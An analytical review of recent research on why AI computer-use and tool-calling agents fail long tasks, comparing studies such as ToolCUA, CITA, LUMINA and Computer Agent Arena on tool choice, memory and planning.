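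GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost equal partial scores on *OSWorld 2.0* but failed its tasks in nearly opposite ways. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which compares 27 models on 191 tasks, reports that models from the same company choose similar combinations of tools but can organise their calls very differently. This suggests that tool choice and the organisation of work vary somewhat independently. However, the comparison of tool combinations covers tasks that both of the models being compared solved, so it is evidence about habits more than failures.

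### ToolCUA: training on mixed paths

Changing an agent and measuring what improves is a more direct test than comparing finished models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCUA*, trained the small model Qwen3-VL-8B to choose between the screen and tool calls:

1. They took recordings of successful runs that used only the screen. A larger model invented tools that could replace stretches of clicks, such as `chrome_open_language_settings`. Each imaginary call led to the real screenshot at the end of the stretch it replaced, so nobody had to build the tool.
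2. They mixed clicks and tool calls within each recording. The small model learned to imitate these mixed runs, then practised the steps where a run switches from one route to the other.
3. The model then attempted whole tasks with working tools. When it succeeded, it earned extra reward for using a tool on tasks that benefit from one, for avoiding tools on other tasks, and for taking fewer steps.

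The table shows accuracy on the 333 feasible tasks of OSWorld-MCP, with a limit of 50 steps:

| Model | Screen only | Screen and tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 29.0% | 28.2% | −0.8 |
| ToolCUA-8B | 42.9% | 46.8% | +3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.7% | 43.5% | −4.2 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 52.6% | 40.5% | −12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 48.4% | −13.5 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that choosing between tools and the screen confuses most agents, but some of the losses they report may have another explanation. In their study, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 47.7% by screen alone and 43.5% with tools. Jia and colleagues had found that it gained about three points from tools, rising from 40.1% to 43.3%. The two studies nearly agree on its accuracy with tools and differ mainly on its accuracy by screen alone. A better screen-only set-up would make tools look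 harmful even if the agent used them just as well.

Most of ToolCUA's gain was not specific to tools. Having tools lowered accuracy by 0.8 points before training and raised it by 3.9 points afterwards, so better tool use accounts for about 4.7 points of the gain, while accuracy using the screen alone rose by 13.9 points. Accuracy also rose slightly more on tasks that tools don't help (20.0 points) than on tasks that they do (18.1 points). Even after training, only about a third of the model's successes on tool-friendly tasks involved a tool call. Hu and colleagues also trained a version on the screen alone, with a similar amount of initial data, and it reached 42.1%.

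The study also bears on composition. In the final stage, the model practised only tasks within one application, yet its success on tasks spanning several rose from 9.8% before training to 23.9%. The rival view can explain this gain if a task with several applications is simply a longer task. The percentages fit 92 multi-application tasks, which would mean that success on the remaining tasks rose from about 35% to 56%. The same improvement per step would have raised success on multi-application tasks from 9.8% to about 27%, and chance could explain the difference between that and the observed 23.9%. Hu and colleagues don't report results by task length, so the effect on long tasks is unknown.

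Adding missing command-line skills is a more selective way to repair tool use. It helped one agent without any change to its model, so a lack of general ability can't have been the whole cause of that agent's tool-use failures.

### CITA: comparing calls before making one

A wrong tool call can also start a failure on a long task. In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 95% of failed runs still could not be recovered after the agent went back one step, and 76% after it went back four. At 49% of the points where the researchers could compare two tools in the same situation, the model preferred the one that led to success less often.

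In their method, CITA, the agent proposes several possible tool calls, and a second model estimates the chance that the whole task will succeed after each one. The second model multiplies each estimate by its confidence in it, and the agent makes the call with the highest result. The second model learns from pairs of choices in the same situation, which come from recorded runs, a simulation and a language model's judgements. The researchers also use its estimates as a reward when they train the agent.

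They tested the method on tool tasks of different lengths, with two small models. The table compares CITA's success rate with that of the best earlier method in each case:

| Benchmark | Calls per task | Qwen2.5-7B: earlier best | Qwen2.5-7B: CITA | Llama3.1-8B: earlier best | Llama3.1-8B: CITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOUCAN | 3.2 | 32.7% | 54.2% | 38.6% | 47.1% |
| TRAJECT-Bench | 6.4 | 43.2% | 48.3% | 53.0% | 55.7% |
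| Toolathlon | 13.5 | 32.7% | 47.8% | 38.4% | 45.1% |

The gain was largest on TOUCAN, where tasks are short but the agent must choose from 15,294 tools, as expected from a repair for tool selection. Success also rose on Toolathlon's longer tasks, but that doesn't show that the two failures share a cause. A longer task contains more tool choices, so better choices should help even if the agent forgets as much as before. Separating the two failures would require counting forgotten constraints as well, or testing long tasks with few tools. The researchers measured only tool selection and task success, and none of the tasks used a screen.

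The scores aren't comparable with other Toolathlon results because GPT-4o judged success from the record of each run, whereas the original benchmark uses scripts.

Broader training with tools also seems to help with long tasks. *Agent-World* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that, after training in synthetic tool environments, improved most on long search and coding tasks. This suggests that tool use and long-horizon planning depend on a shared ability, unless the training tasks were themselves long enough to teach planning and memory directly.

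Models with similar training in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) also outscored their original versions, but they still succeeded less often in τ-bench runs with more tool calls. The training seems to have improved tool use without fixing a separate problem with long runs. However, accumulated errors would produce the same pattern, and some runs may be long because the agent was already struggling.

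### Repairs for long tasks

*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating poor planning from lost task state. It tests mainly Qwen3 models in three simple games. In one, the agent removes items from a list by position, and each removal changes the position of the items after it. At every turn, a program could give the agent the next step of an ideal plan, give it the current state, or replace the history of the run with a short summary.

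Help with planning consistently improved success, while the value of the other two kinds of help depended on the game and the model. This suggests that different kinds of help address different parts of a long-task failure, but the separation is incomplete. The program that gives planning hints has to know the current state to work out the best next step, so a hint can also make up for an agent losing track of that state. The experiment can't show whether errors in tool calls have a separate cause, because the games use very simple actions to avoid those errors. The agents also chose the right action at most steps and still failed many tasks, as the rival view predicts.

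External memory has a more selective effect. *Leto* (2026) describes a system that stores facts from earlier in a task and supplies them later. In chains of related search questions, the system gave no gain on the first question and a gain of about 14 percentage points on the eighth. A general improvement in reliability should have helped on the first question too. In chains of six purchases, the gain grew from 1.3 points to 7.3.

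But the comparison was with an agent that had no memory system, so the growing gain shows that later questions depend on earlier facts, not how often agents lose a fact that their harness has kept. The system's main scores, for progress and completed chains, also don't distinguish wrong tool calls from other errors.

It also matters when an agent receives a fact. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a second agent that keeps a store of facts and unfinished subgoals and decides when to remind the first. Showing the first agent the whole store at every step improved its results, but by 2.8 points less than choosing what to show. Reminders without a store improved results on telecom tasks but worsened them on airline tasks. An agent can therefore have the right fact in its input and still not use it.

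*Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) measures success at successive stages of a task, which makes it easier to distinguish a memory repair from a general improvement. With Mem0, an existing memory system, success fell markedly in later stages. A method called Hooks had the smallest decline, while another called Foresight had the highest success at every stage. A memory repair should reduce the decline, but higher success from the start could have many causes.

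There is less evidence from agents that work on a screen. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026) lets a phone agent condense its own history and save facts from earlier screens. A large Qwen model using this method completed 62.5% of the tasks in a memory benchmark at least once in three attempts, more than agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

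*MemU-Bench* (2026) gives agents vague instructions, and they have to recover the missing details from a long history of the user's activity. Simple summaries of that history helped general models far more than they helped agents trained specifically for screen control. Operating a screen and using remembered information therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

Checking and replanning are harder to assess because developers usually add them alongside other changes. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a harness with separate mechanisms for knowledge, context, task state, feasibility and validation. For example, the harness reads a file back from disk after the agent saves it. Developers can't tell from such an agent's total score which mechanism helped unless they switch them off one at a time. *VLAA-GUI* reports tests of this kind, but their overall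 scores don't show whether the agent also made fewer wrong tool calls.

OSExpert's exploration has the clearest effect on composition of any repair, helping far more with combined functions than with ordinary tasks. That difference is too large to come from a small gain in reliability per step, but it could come from practice on similar combinations.

Another approach is to make a task harder in several ways at once. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) varies task length, the number of decoys and the share of tool calls that fail because of a simulated fault. More tool faults lowered one Qwen model's scores at every length and difficulty level. This design could show whether tool faults do more damage in longer tasks, which would suggest a shared mechanism. But the faults come from the service, so the test measures how well the agent recovers rather than how well it chooses tools.

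In *LiveClawBench* (2026), different kinds of task difficulty changed agents' behaviour, such as looping and error handling, in different ways. These patterns are useful for diagnosis, but a single underlying weakness could still produce different behaviour in different tasks.

### Failures on real users' tasks

Agents also show different kinds of failure outside fixed benchmarks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, let users set their own tasks. Two anonymous agents attempted each task on identical virtual computers. The user then judged whether each had succeeded and which was better. After filtering, the researchers had 2,201 votes on 12 agents. They describe four patterns that go beyond ordinary misclicks and missing plans:

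- **Wrong tools:** CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as use the screen, often wrote code for tasks that were easier to do on the screen. Its errors were sometimes invisible in the recording.
- **Memory lapses and plan drift:** agents lost track of information or intermediate goals when converting many files or compiling a season's statistics.
- **Too little asking:** when an instruction left out a detail such as a file's location, agents often guessed.
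- **Imprecise actions:** agents scrolled wrongly, clicked on things that don't respond, or added text where they should have replaced it.

Some agents showed one weakness without another. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was good at asking users for missing details but often forgot intermediate goals. This hints that asking and remembering are separate abilities, although the researchers give only examples of these patterns and don't say how often they occurred.

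CoAct-1 and Claude Sonnet 4 may have opposite strengths. CoAct-1 scored 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 41% to 44% for Sonnet 4 with at least 50 steps. On users' tasks, CoAct-1 succeeded 41.8% of the time and Sonnet 4 succeeded 52.0% of the time. One general ability can't easily explain that reversal. But CoAct-1 has only 110 votes, so the difference on users' tasks could conceivably be due to chance. The agents also differ in their underlying model and harness, so tool choice may not be the cause of the reversal.

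Observation of this kind can show that a failure happens in ordinary use and that benchmarks may miss it, but not what caused it, because nobody reruns the task with only one thing changed. For example, an agent that converts each file correctly 98% of the time finishes a batch of 40 without error only 45% of the time. A user may mistake the one missed file for a memory lapse.

The finding on questions has a similar problem. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more comparisons than those that asked none or many. Asking may have helped them, but better agents may also ask more sensible questions, and some tasks may both call for a question and be easy to solve.

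Wang and colleagues record the software and starting set-up of each virtual computer, so researchers could rerun many of the failed tasks while giving the agent one kind of help at a time. They could repeat a fact the agent forgot, name the right tool or supply the missing detail, then compare the results with reruns without help to allow for chance. If each kind of help led a different group of runs to succeed, the failures would have separate causes, at least in those tasks. If the same runs succeeded whichever help the agent received, a shared cause would be more likely.
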